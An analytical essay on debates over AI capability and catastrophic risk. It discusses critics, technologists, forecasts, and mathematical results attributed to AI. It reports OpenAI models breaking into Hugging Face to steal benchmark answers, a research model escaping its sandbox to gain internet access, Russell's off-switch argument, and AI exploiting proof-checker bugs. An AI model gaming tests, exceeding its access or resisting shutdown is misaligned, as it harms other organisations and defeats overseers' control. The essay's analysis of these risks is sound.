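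The medallists object to companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn it from a textbook. A machine that produces solutions quickly and in bulk breaks the link between solving a problem and understanding it. Companies rush out results without properly describing their methods or earlier work, which raises questions of plagiarism. Unless mathematicians are willing to absorb the results, the ideas in them "would never become fully alive". The medallists also worry about students, who develop by working on problems.

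Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September. In one response, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections "will not age well". He argues that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to understand what an AI produces, and that this need not be a fault.

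In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, the medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) agreed that there is a crisis but not that understanding is everyone's primary goal. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, and he did not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong. His research group in Cambridge had been studying how people find proofs so that computers could do the same. He writes that language models now "clearly" prove interesting theorems without the insights from such research, which has removed one of the group's main motives. OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him.

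So the medallists, Nguyen and Gowers disagree about the purpose of mathematics but hardly at all about what AI can do. The declaration refers to "a general threat to intellectual work", and its signatories had more pride at stake than almost anyone, yet they did not belittle AI's abilities. They may be unusual, because they can check the proofs themselves, which makes the proofs harder to dismiss. Other mathematicians hold similar views. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Najib Idrissi (2026) writes that he uses language models heavily in his research and is "extremely concerned" about their environmental, economic and political consequences. A mathematician named Grochow told Coda Story that people can dispute how useful the models are, "but you can't say it's all BS".

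### Claims about capability in the critics' own case

Bender writes that whether "AI" is a thing is not "the conversation we need to be having". She is right when the issue is low wages or unaccountable ministers. But she often makes claims on that question herself, and those claims need the same evidence as anyone else's.

In the encyclopedia article, Bender says that the technologies sold as AI are "all separate systems" and "all purpose-built". This is true of a chess program and a face-recognition system but misleading about language models, which Idrissi uses to find references, explain unfamiliar mathematics, write code and attempt proofs.

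She also says that claims of "reasoning" rest on performance in finite tests and remain unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports more bluntly that she thinks these systems do not reason or create. If reasoning means working through a problem in many steps to a correct answer, the medallists' admission is strong evidence against her view. If it means conscious thought, no test result can refute her claim, but the claim then gives no reason to expect wrong answers. The demand for a theory is too strict in either case. People took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. A theory would help to predict failures, but testing a system on enough new problems can show that it succeeds.

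Bender relies on a 2022 survey of documented failures for her statement that there is a "lack of evidence of reliability". Such a survey is good evidence of how systems fail, but it cannot establish how often they fail, because nobody reports the cases where a system works. The survey also predates ChatGPT.

Two further claims are about economics. In *Media*, Bender lists an article she wrote with Alex Hanna for the Japanese edition of *WIRED* in December 2025, whose title predicts that productivity gains from AI will prove an illusion. Productivity statistics can test that prediction. According to Duran's summary in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), Gebru thinks that AI data centres "aren't really necessary". Whether society needs them depends partly on how much people gain from the systems they run, so their electricity costs alone cannot settle the question.

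If these claims are wrong, some may amount to minimisation, but calling them denial would require evidence that the person making them partly knows they are wrong.

### How underrating a system weakens criticism of it

Dave Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, distinguishes two ways a technology can do damage. It may work as intended but have unexpected results at scale, or it may not work but spread into important institutions anyway. His example of the second is ShotSpotter, a network of microphones meant to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In 2012 journalists asked whether such surveillance was acceptable. According to Karpf, the more urgent problem was that it made too many mistakes, so police forces wasted millions and harassed innocent people, many of them black. A critic who assumed that ShotSpotter worked would have missed the main harm.

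It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of objecting to a system only because it fails. Suppose campaigners oppose face recognition only because it misidentifies people with dark skin. If the manufacturer fixes the errors, the campaigners lose their argument and the police gain a much more powerful means of following everyone. Bender avoids this mistake when she writes that the stakes are high both when such systems are accurate and when they fail. The medallists avoid it too, since their complaint grows stronger with every problem that AI solves. Other harms, such as the use of artists' work without payment, stay the same whether the product is good or bad.

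Underrating AI, which the researcher Samuel Bowman calls "underclaiming", also damages critics' credibility. Someone who has just watched a chatbot do what an expert said it could not do may stop listening when the same expert talks about data workers' wages. Karpf, a sceptic himself, concedes that sceptics can seem to have said that AI could manage text but not images, then images but not video, without ever admitting how fast it was improving. He understands why Newton found this frustrating.

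Karpf replies that enthusiasts have been wrong as well. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would replace them within five years. Karpf judges mistaken predictions more harshly when they come from the more powerful, because a company raising billions on a false promise can do more damage than a professor who wrongly doubts the technology. That is a sensible way to decide whom to scrutinise first, but sceptics also have influence, especially over the people they want to protect. A translators' union that believes machine translations will always need correcting may fight for and win a better hourly rate for corrections, only for clients to stop requesting that work soon afterwards.

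## Technologists who accept the capabilities and play down the danger

Unlike Bender, several of the people who build and finance AI think it is powerful and should spread quickly, but they dismiss fears of catastrophe. In September 2026 they faced a warning from Jacob Coxon, who wrote that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI "earnestly believe [AI] could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). He soon repeated his warning on national television (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of the two companies, were also talking about slowing down.

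Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, gave the bluntest answer. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that in July he told Axios the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense". In September he told CBS that the world had a "0% chance" of ending in 2030. He called concern about safety legitimate but thought the dire warnings had no basis in science. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes his guess about why people give these warnings.

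Only weeks earlier, as Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out, Huang had said that AI companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since a company can lose control of a product without endangering the species. But zero is an odd number to choose. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E is

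P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E),

so if P(H) starts at zero, no evidence can raise it. Someone who meant the figure literally would not be a sceptic, because a sceptic's mind can change. Huang was probably speaking for effect, since he also said that developers should go "not faster than we should".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency chief until March 2026 and still chairs President Trump's council of science advisers. He said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

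Sriram Krishnan, another investor, helped shape Trump's AI policy. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was leaving the White House at the end of June to start an AI policy institution. His best-known remark is about capability more than danger. After GPT-5's disappointing launch in August 2025, he wrote that the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong, though a single product launch could hardly disprove it.

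### Whether a machine would want power

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. He has long argued that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans and other social animals seek dominance because it helped their ancestors survive. They argued that AI did not evolve that way, so it will not want to rule anyone unless somebody builds the wish in. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the point more crudely in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will.

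Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the main reply when he debated LeCun online in 2019. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise. Someone will switch it off on the way with probability p, and the effort of disabling the switch lowers its score by c. Its expected score is 1 − p if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables it, so it disables the switch whenever p is greater than c. If p is 0.05 and c is 0.01, its expected score is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 if it disables it. The robot does this without any survival instinct or lust for power, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off.

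LeCun answered that engineers would build safeguards into the robot's goals. A large enough penalty for touching the off switch would make the robot leave it alone. But the robot might still lock the kitchen door to keep people out, so the engineers would have to foresee each way it could resist being switched off or find a general rule that covers them all.

LeCun told Forlini that the OpenAI models involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but it is very close to Russell's point. The models needed no inclination towards crime, because breaking into another company was a means to a better test score. LeCun is right that they showed no desire to dominate anyone, and stealing test answers is far from seizing power. His argument rules out a desire to dominate as a cause of dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't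 rule out the pursuit of an assigned goal by harmful means.

### Correcting faults as they appear

LeCun attributes such incidents to bad engineering. He says the isolated test environments meant to contain the models were "leaky and horribly designed", and calls the incidents "totally preventable". *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He also said that an all-powerful system cannot suddenly appear, because AI improves gradually in several fields. Huang compares AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced, and wants governments to regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of theoretical harm.

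Nvidia offers an example of how this is supposed to work, with engineers identifying a fault and a company then selling a remedy. About two months after the attack, it released a safety platform for AI agents. One part, OpenShell, isolates an agent and restricts its access to files, networks and passwords. Another, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate hardware and, according to the company, can stop it within milliseconds if it tries to leave. An Nvidia vice-president said the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face breach if OpenAI had used it early on.

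Most technology becomes safe this way, but the law also helped make cars and aircraft safe. American law has required seat belts in new cars since 1968, and an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it. Engineers also learned from crashes that killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to examine. The method fails if a fault first appears in a system that can hide it or resist repair. This could happen even if ability improves gradually, because a small improvement may be enough to get past the last barrier.

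LeCun says that many AI companies don't understand the basics of cybersecurity, which makes his "zero concerns" harder to explain. If he is right, these accidents are preventable, but the people in charge may not prevent them. He also said in Seoul that today's AI merely replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software. That is a large exception, because an AI system trying to escape its confinement would mainly need to be good at software.

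### The cost of waiting

Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, of October 2023, argues that slowing AI costs lives and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The reply is that haste may cost lives too. Suppose that AI would save a million people a year once it was ready, and that waiting a year would lower the probability of human extinction by r. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

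r × 8,000,000,000 > 1,000,000,

that is, if r is more than one in 8,000. Anyone who thinks the danger is real and that waiting would reduce it even slightly should therefore accept the delay. But Andreessen doubts both conditions, and if either is false the million deaths buy nothing. Sums like this can also justify almost any precaution against an imaginary danger, because nobody can measure a probability of one in 8,000 for an event that has never happened. A government could avoid part of the dilemma by delaying only the largest general-purpose models and leaving specialised medical systems alone.

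Sacks does not object if companies choose to delay. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that he told them the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He refused to suspend competition law so that they could "form a cartel", or to create an approval process that would override product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Huang similarly complained that the companies were really asking for relief from existing laws. Both men have a point, because official approval could protect companies from lawsuits.

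However, a company cannot pay out more in damages than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a product with a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $5 billion, so liability gives it far too little reason to be careful. After an extinction, nobody could sue. Sacks's advice that the companies should simply agree also runs into competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. If he thinks an agreement on safety would be lawful, the government could say so in advance without suspending any law.

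### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest scholarly case that AI's risks are moderate. Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They call AI "normal" to compare it with technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades and under human control.

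Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process of people adopting those products and institutions reorganising around them. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods to suit it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected.

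They also expect people to stay in control. They think the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which greater intelligence does not automatically bring. In their view, companies can limit an AI system's permissions, monitor what it does and install automatic cut-offs, much as they do with dangerous machinery, and supervising AI would become a large part of human work. They argue that nobody will put a system in charge of anything important before it has proved itself on lesser tasks, which would reveal a tendency to misread instructions.

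Unlike most writers on either side, Narayanan and Kapoor made predictions that others can check. They wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events. This has narrowly held so far. Professional forecasters on Metaculus led the best bots by 20 points in the summer of 2025, and the two were level a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. Neither result is quite what they had in mind, since the donors, for example, were not being cheated, but both make the prediction look less likely to hold.

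The attack on Hugging Face exposes a weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control. Slow adoption protects people from a system that has power only when someone grants it, but the OpenAI models got into another company's computers without being given access. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better cut-offs would have contained the models and that Hugging Face survived, which is what they mean by resilience.

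These technologists prefer resilience to keeping powerful AI in a few hands. A model asked to write a polite email to a customer cannot tell whether the user is a scammer, so training it to refuse such requests would achieve little. Spam filters and browser warnings protect the recipient regardless of who or what wrote the message. Restricting AI to a handful of companies would also create single points of failure. This approach is sensible for harms from which society can recover, but it offers much less protection against a disaster that kills everyone. For that, they rely on their judgement that such a disaster is too speculative to justify drastic policies now.

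### The exchange with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* appeared in the same month and describes a very different future. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In their scenario, one company uses AI to automate its own AI research in 2027 and soon has superintelligence. In one of the two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone.

Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would not prevent this, because the only company that has to adopt the AI is the one that built it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has bottlenecks of its own, a view close to Chollet's. In July 2025 the *AI 2027* group added that ordinary adoption was not so slow either, since doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots for serious work without waiting for their institutions.

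The two groups then published a joint essay in the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do almost anything people can, and that it would stop being normal if such a system arrived and spread soon. They mainly disagreed about when, or whether, that will happen. Both groups expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and to exhaust most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some mundane tasks. They accepted that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend, is unsolved, and that AI should not control critical systems. They favoured audits and reporting by AI companies, and wanted governments to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

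Narayanan and Kapoor only partly support Huang's position. They share his dislike of policies based on speculative dangers, but they consider alignment unsolved and want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion, so they do not put the danger at zero.

### Doubt as a political tool

Huang and Sacks attribute the warnings to the motives of the people who give them. In 2018 Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), asked what motives might lie behind the reassurances. GCRI's *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* summarises his analysis of politicised scepticism, which he contrasts with intellectual scepticism that seeks to understand the subject better.

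Baum's model is the "tobacco strategy" of calling the science unsettled so that governments will not regulate a product. Other industries later used this strategy against research on acid rain, global warming and toxic chemicals. ExxonMobil's own scientists confirmed climate science while the company's publicity cast doubt on it.

In 2018 Baum found only hints of anything similar in AI. Some academics seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, since earlier periods of hype had ended in cuts to research funding. Executives at Google's parent company and Facebook had expressed doubts that suited their businesses. Baum criticised the psychologist Steven Pinker for poorly informed remarks but admitted that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. Pinker returned to the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026), which distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI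 doom".

Baum thought politicised doubt could work even better for AI than for tobacco. Doctors outside the tobacco industry studied smoking, but many of the people who know most about AI earn their living by building it. He compared this to leaving cancer research to the agronomists who grow tobacco. Superintelligence also does not exist yet, so uncertainty about it is hard to remove. Some of the companies involved also run the search engines and social networks where the public would hear the arguments.

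Some of what Baum was watching for has since happened. Regulation became a serious prospect, and the tone changed. In 2018 Baum could find only one notable personal attack, by a writer who compared Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump and apologised. In 2026 LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". Andreessen's firm was also among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the AI industry. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, accuses Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz of wanting access and power all along, and quotes their complaints that President Biden would not meet them. The state may also acquire a financial interest, as Trump was considering government stakes in AI companies, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan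 to leave position* (2026).

However, people can lobby against a law without spreading doubts they don't hold. The comparison with tobacco is also weak on a central point, because cigarette makers disputed an established finding, whereas Baum says scientists have reached no consensus on superintelligence. He takes no side on whether the sceptics are right. He also has a stake in the matter, since his institute studies catastrophes and depends on donations.

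Baum first asks honest sceptics to avoid platforms that would use them as political tools. He wants researchers to work towards a consensus and publicise it, and to talk to AI companies before the companies settle into a policy of denial. A second paper, which he describes in *October Newsletter* as "all about solutions", deals with misinformation. Psychologists have found that false beliefs are hard to remove, so he puts prevention before correction. For correction, he repeats the usual advice to state the truth first, warn readers before repeating a false claim, and replace the claim with an explanation of what is true. These methods suit false statements about specific events but don't help with an honest disagreement over forecasts for 2030. An official who used them in such a disagreement would be spreading propaganda.

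### The charge that warnings are marketing

AI companies could also profit from fear. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture its regulators, and many critics on the left suspect something similar. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of the charge. The first is that the warnings advertise the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. The second, which is close to Bender's complaint, is that the warnings distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The third and most popular is that the warnings persuade governments to let only a few large companies build AI.

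The third version is the most plausible. Andreessen compares it to American Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it wicked and bootleggers made fortunes from the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI could afford an elaborate approval process much more easily than a new competitor, and they would probably help design the tests. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. Anthropic has promised to work with independent evaluators, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), but Sacks has questioned the independence of one of them, METR. Even Baum suggested in 2018 that companies might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and escape regulation, just as polluters advertise concern for the environment.

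Alexander's best evidence against the charge is that Amodei worried about AI before he had an AI product to sell, so he can hardly have invented the fear to sell one. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei was discussing with Eliezer Yudkowsky how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already saying in public that AI companies would have to cooperate to avoid a careless race. But a sincere belief can still be profitable, and a company whose founder sincerely fears AI can hire people who promote that fear for profit.

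Alexander also points to worried experts outside the companies. One is Bengio, who was still warning in a CBS News interview that "We're racing towards huge dangers". Alexander overstates this a little when he says that neither Bengio nor Hinton had ties to a major AI company, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023. Alexander also co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is defending his own side. LeCun, on the other side, calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The warnings could still be meant as marketing, but if LeCun is right about their effect, the companies have had good reason to stop making them.

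Resignations are harder to explain as marketing. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. According to Alexander, Coxon probably gave up millions. Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken".

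In an interview with Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, the eminent machine-learning researcher describes the young people who resign over the dangers of AI as naive 25-year-olds, many of them not really engineers, who enjoy feeling virtuous and important. He says they claim to give up money but already have their stock options. Their contracts could settle the point about money. His other claims might explain why someone wants attention, but they do not explain why Hinton and Bengio, who are older and already well known, give similar warnings.

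Delays by the companies themselves are weaker evidence of sincerity. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its report *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It did so after a research model had gained limited internet access, and any company might pause after an embarrassing accident. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had forced it to. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This costs it sales, so it is better evidence that the company is sincere, provided the pause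 lasts.

### What would show bad faith

A financial interest shows only that someone would gain from being believed. Huang sells chips, LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, and Amodei sells the models he warns about. A critic alleging bad faith would have to show that one of them does not believe what he says or does not care whether it is true.

The best proof would be a private record that contradicts the public one, as with ExxonMobil. An internal Nvidia assessment that human extinction was a serious possibility would be damning for Huang, and a plan to use extinction as a sales pitch would be damning for Anthropic. Secret payments to supposedly independent experts would count against either side. It would also count against a company if it told investors one thing and voters another, or pressed for safety rules that exempted its own models.

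One insider's public account is evidence against the marketing theory. In 2017 Page Hedley, an ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired at OpenAI, proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent a dangerous race. Hedley later told *The New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman could not see how this would help the company and kept asking how they could raise more money and win. This is one man's memory of old meetings, and a company can change its mind about what makes money. But it suggests that at least one of OpenAI's leaders then saw cooperation on safety as an obstacle to making money. No comparable account has emerged of Huang's change of tone between August and September 2026. Emails showing that he hardened his line to protect chip sales would be evidence of bad faith, while a technical assessment that had reassured him would be evidence of good faith.

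## Whether the doubted capabilities arrived

People can later check claims about what AI cannot do, whatever the speaker's motives. A fair check requires knowing who made the claim, when, about which system, and roughly what result would have refuted it. "GPT-3 cannot reason about everyday objects", written in 2020, describes one model, so a later model's success would not refute it. That success would refute "Language models will never reason about everyday objects", which covers all language models. Other claims are too vague to score. Gary Marcus's forecast that AI "will soon flame out", which Platformer quotes, has no date and no definition of flaming out. Enthusiasts' promises that AI will soon change everything are just as vague.

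### Marcus's early examples

Marcus noticed in 2019 that OpenAI's GPT-2 was terrible at arithmetic. A year later, he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 the beginnings of short everyday stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person has absent-mindedly poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and die. GPT-4 passed the same tests in 2023. The reports were still accurate about the earlier models, but GPT-4's results refuted the conclusion many readers had drawn from them, that no system of this kind could do better.

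Marcus's objection that new models train on his published examples does not apply to unsolved problems in mathematics, because there is no published answer for a model to learn. Someone still has to check that the problem is unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, which is useful, but it had not solved the problems itself.

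That explanation no longer worked seven months later, in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, because no disproof had been published for it to find. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes this as the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In December 2024 Marcus still had good grounds for counting mathematics among the weaknesses of language models, but those grounds did not last long.

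### Moving tests and the AI effect

In Scott Alexander's cycle, critics replace each test that AI passes with a harder one. A critic first argues that a task needs true intelligence, so the model that failed it must lack true intelligence. When a later model succeeds, the critic must conclude either that it has some intelligence or that the task never needed any. The second conclusion may well be right once, but if critics reach it every time, and only after seeing the result, it begins to look as though they would accept no task as evidence of intelligence.

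The cycle is an example of the AI effect, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

Sometimes, though, people are right to change the test. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Deep Blue later beat Garry Kasparov, but it plainly could do nothing except play chess, so Hofstadter was entitled to conclude that chess needed less general intelligence than he had thought. Someone who has not looked at what else a machine can do has a much weaker case for changing the test.

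In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture held that if a polynomial function scales every tiny region by the same nonzero factor, another polynomial function can undo it. For example, the function that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is undone by the one that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that the problem dated from 1939 and that others had verified the answer by the next morning.

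Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, objects that Claude "didn't even solve the conjecture" because it was an inanimate tool, like a piece of chalk. The comparison is no guide to what Claude can do, because Claude suggested a counterexample and chalk can't. Cook may still be right about who deserves the credit, or about whether Claude knew what it had done.

The best protection against the AI effect is to name the test beforehand, and Marcus deserves credit for doing so. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage at least three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to explain what was going on in a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of working code from a plain description, and turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

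The last task seemed a long way off at the time. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had put the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), this "hardly caused a stir". Marcus's wording requires success with every theorem, and this is only one, though a famously difficult one. His prediction that AI would fail the kitchen test looks much more likely to hold.

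### Claims that progress had hit a wall

Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. People used the phrase again in late 2024 and after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Between those two periods, a group at Apple ran experiments that seemed to show such a limit.

For *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They used puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes

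2ⁿ − 1

moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. The models coped with small towers, but by about ten discs they almost always failed. They also wrote less working as they approached the point of collapse, although they had room for more, and giving them the correct procedure did not help.

Many readers took this as proof that the models only pretended to reason. Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude's help and later described as a joke that had got out of hand. It nonetheless contained a serious criticism of another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a boat. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple group had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Lawsen also argued that the longest Hanoi solutions exceeded the amount of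 text a model could produce, and that models did well when he asked for a short program to print the moves.

The limit on text does not explain the failures at ten discs. At about ten tokens (fragments of words) per move, 1,023 moves need about 10,000 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. A simpler explanation is that small slips add up. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it completes n moves without a mistake with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.999, it would solve seven discs 88 per cent of the time, ten discs 36 per cent and twelve discs less than 2 per cent. The results would look like a sudden collapse even though the error rate per move stayed the same. But accumulated slips do not explain the failures on the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 crossings. The models went wrong after a few crossings, perhaps because their training data contained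 fewer examples of that puzzle. The Apple group had therefore found a real weakness, but had not proved that models cannot reason.

A month after Apple's paper, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, writing their proofs in ordinary English. By the end of 2026, AI had produced correct arguments millions of lines long, which would have almost no chance of success if a single error ruined the whole argument. A proof checker improves the odds because it rejects a bad step at once and lets the model try again. If each step has a 0.999 chance of being correct, a model working alone completes 1,023 steps about a third of the time, while a model with a checker always finishes and tries only about 1,024 steps on average.

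Marcus told Newton in December 2024 that generative AI might or might not improve, and that if it did, the cause would probably be something besides more data and computing power. He added that "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't". His forecast has held up fairly well, since much of the later progress came from training models on problems with checkable answers and from giving them longer to work. But people who took "wall" to mean that AI had nearly stopped improving were badly wrong, and the title of his 2022 essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", had encouraged that reading.

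### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and it became the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version, which concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread. If each whole number x had an independent 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, adding up these chances would give the expected number of primes up to any number n. The hypothesis implies that the true count never differs from this by much more than √n. Up to one million, for example, the chances add up to about 78,627 and there are actually 78,498 primes. The difference of 129 is well below √1,000,000, which is 1,000. Computers can check this for individual values of n, but establishing it for every n requires a proof.

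In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but had found a related result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The article rightly corrected an exaggeration, but anyone who took it as a forecast turned out to be wrong within three months.

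On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the code stated the hypothesis correctly, ran without errors, and proved that exact statement, with every step valid.

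Aaronson had pointed out that bugs in Lean once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that an AI with enough motivation could exploit such a bug. To guard against this, the communities ran the proof through several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false argument.

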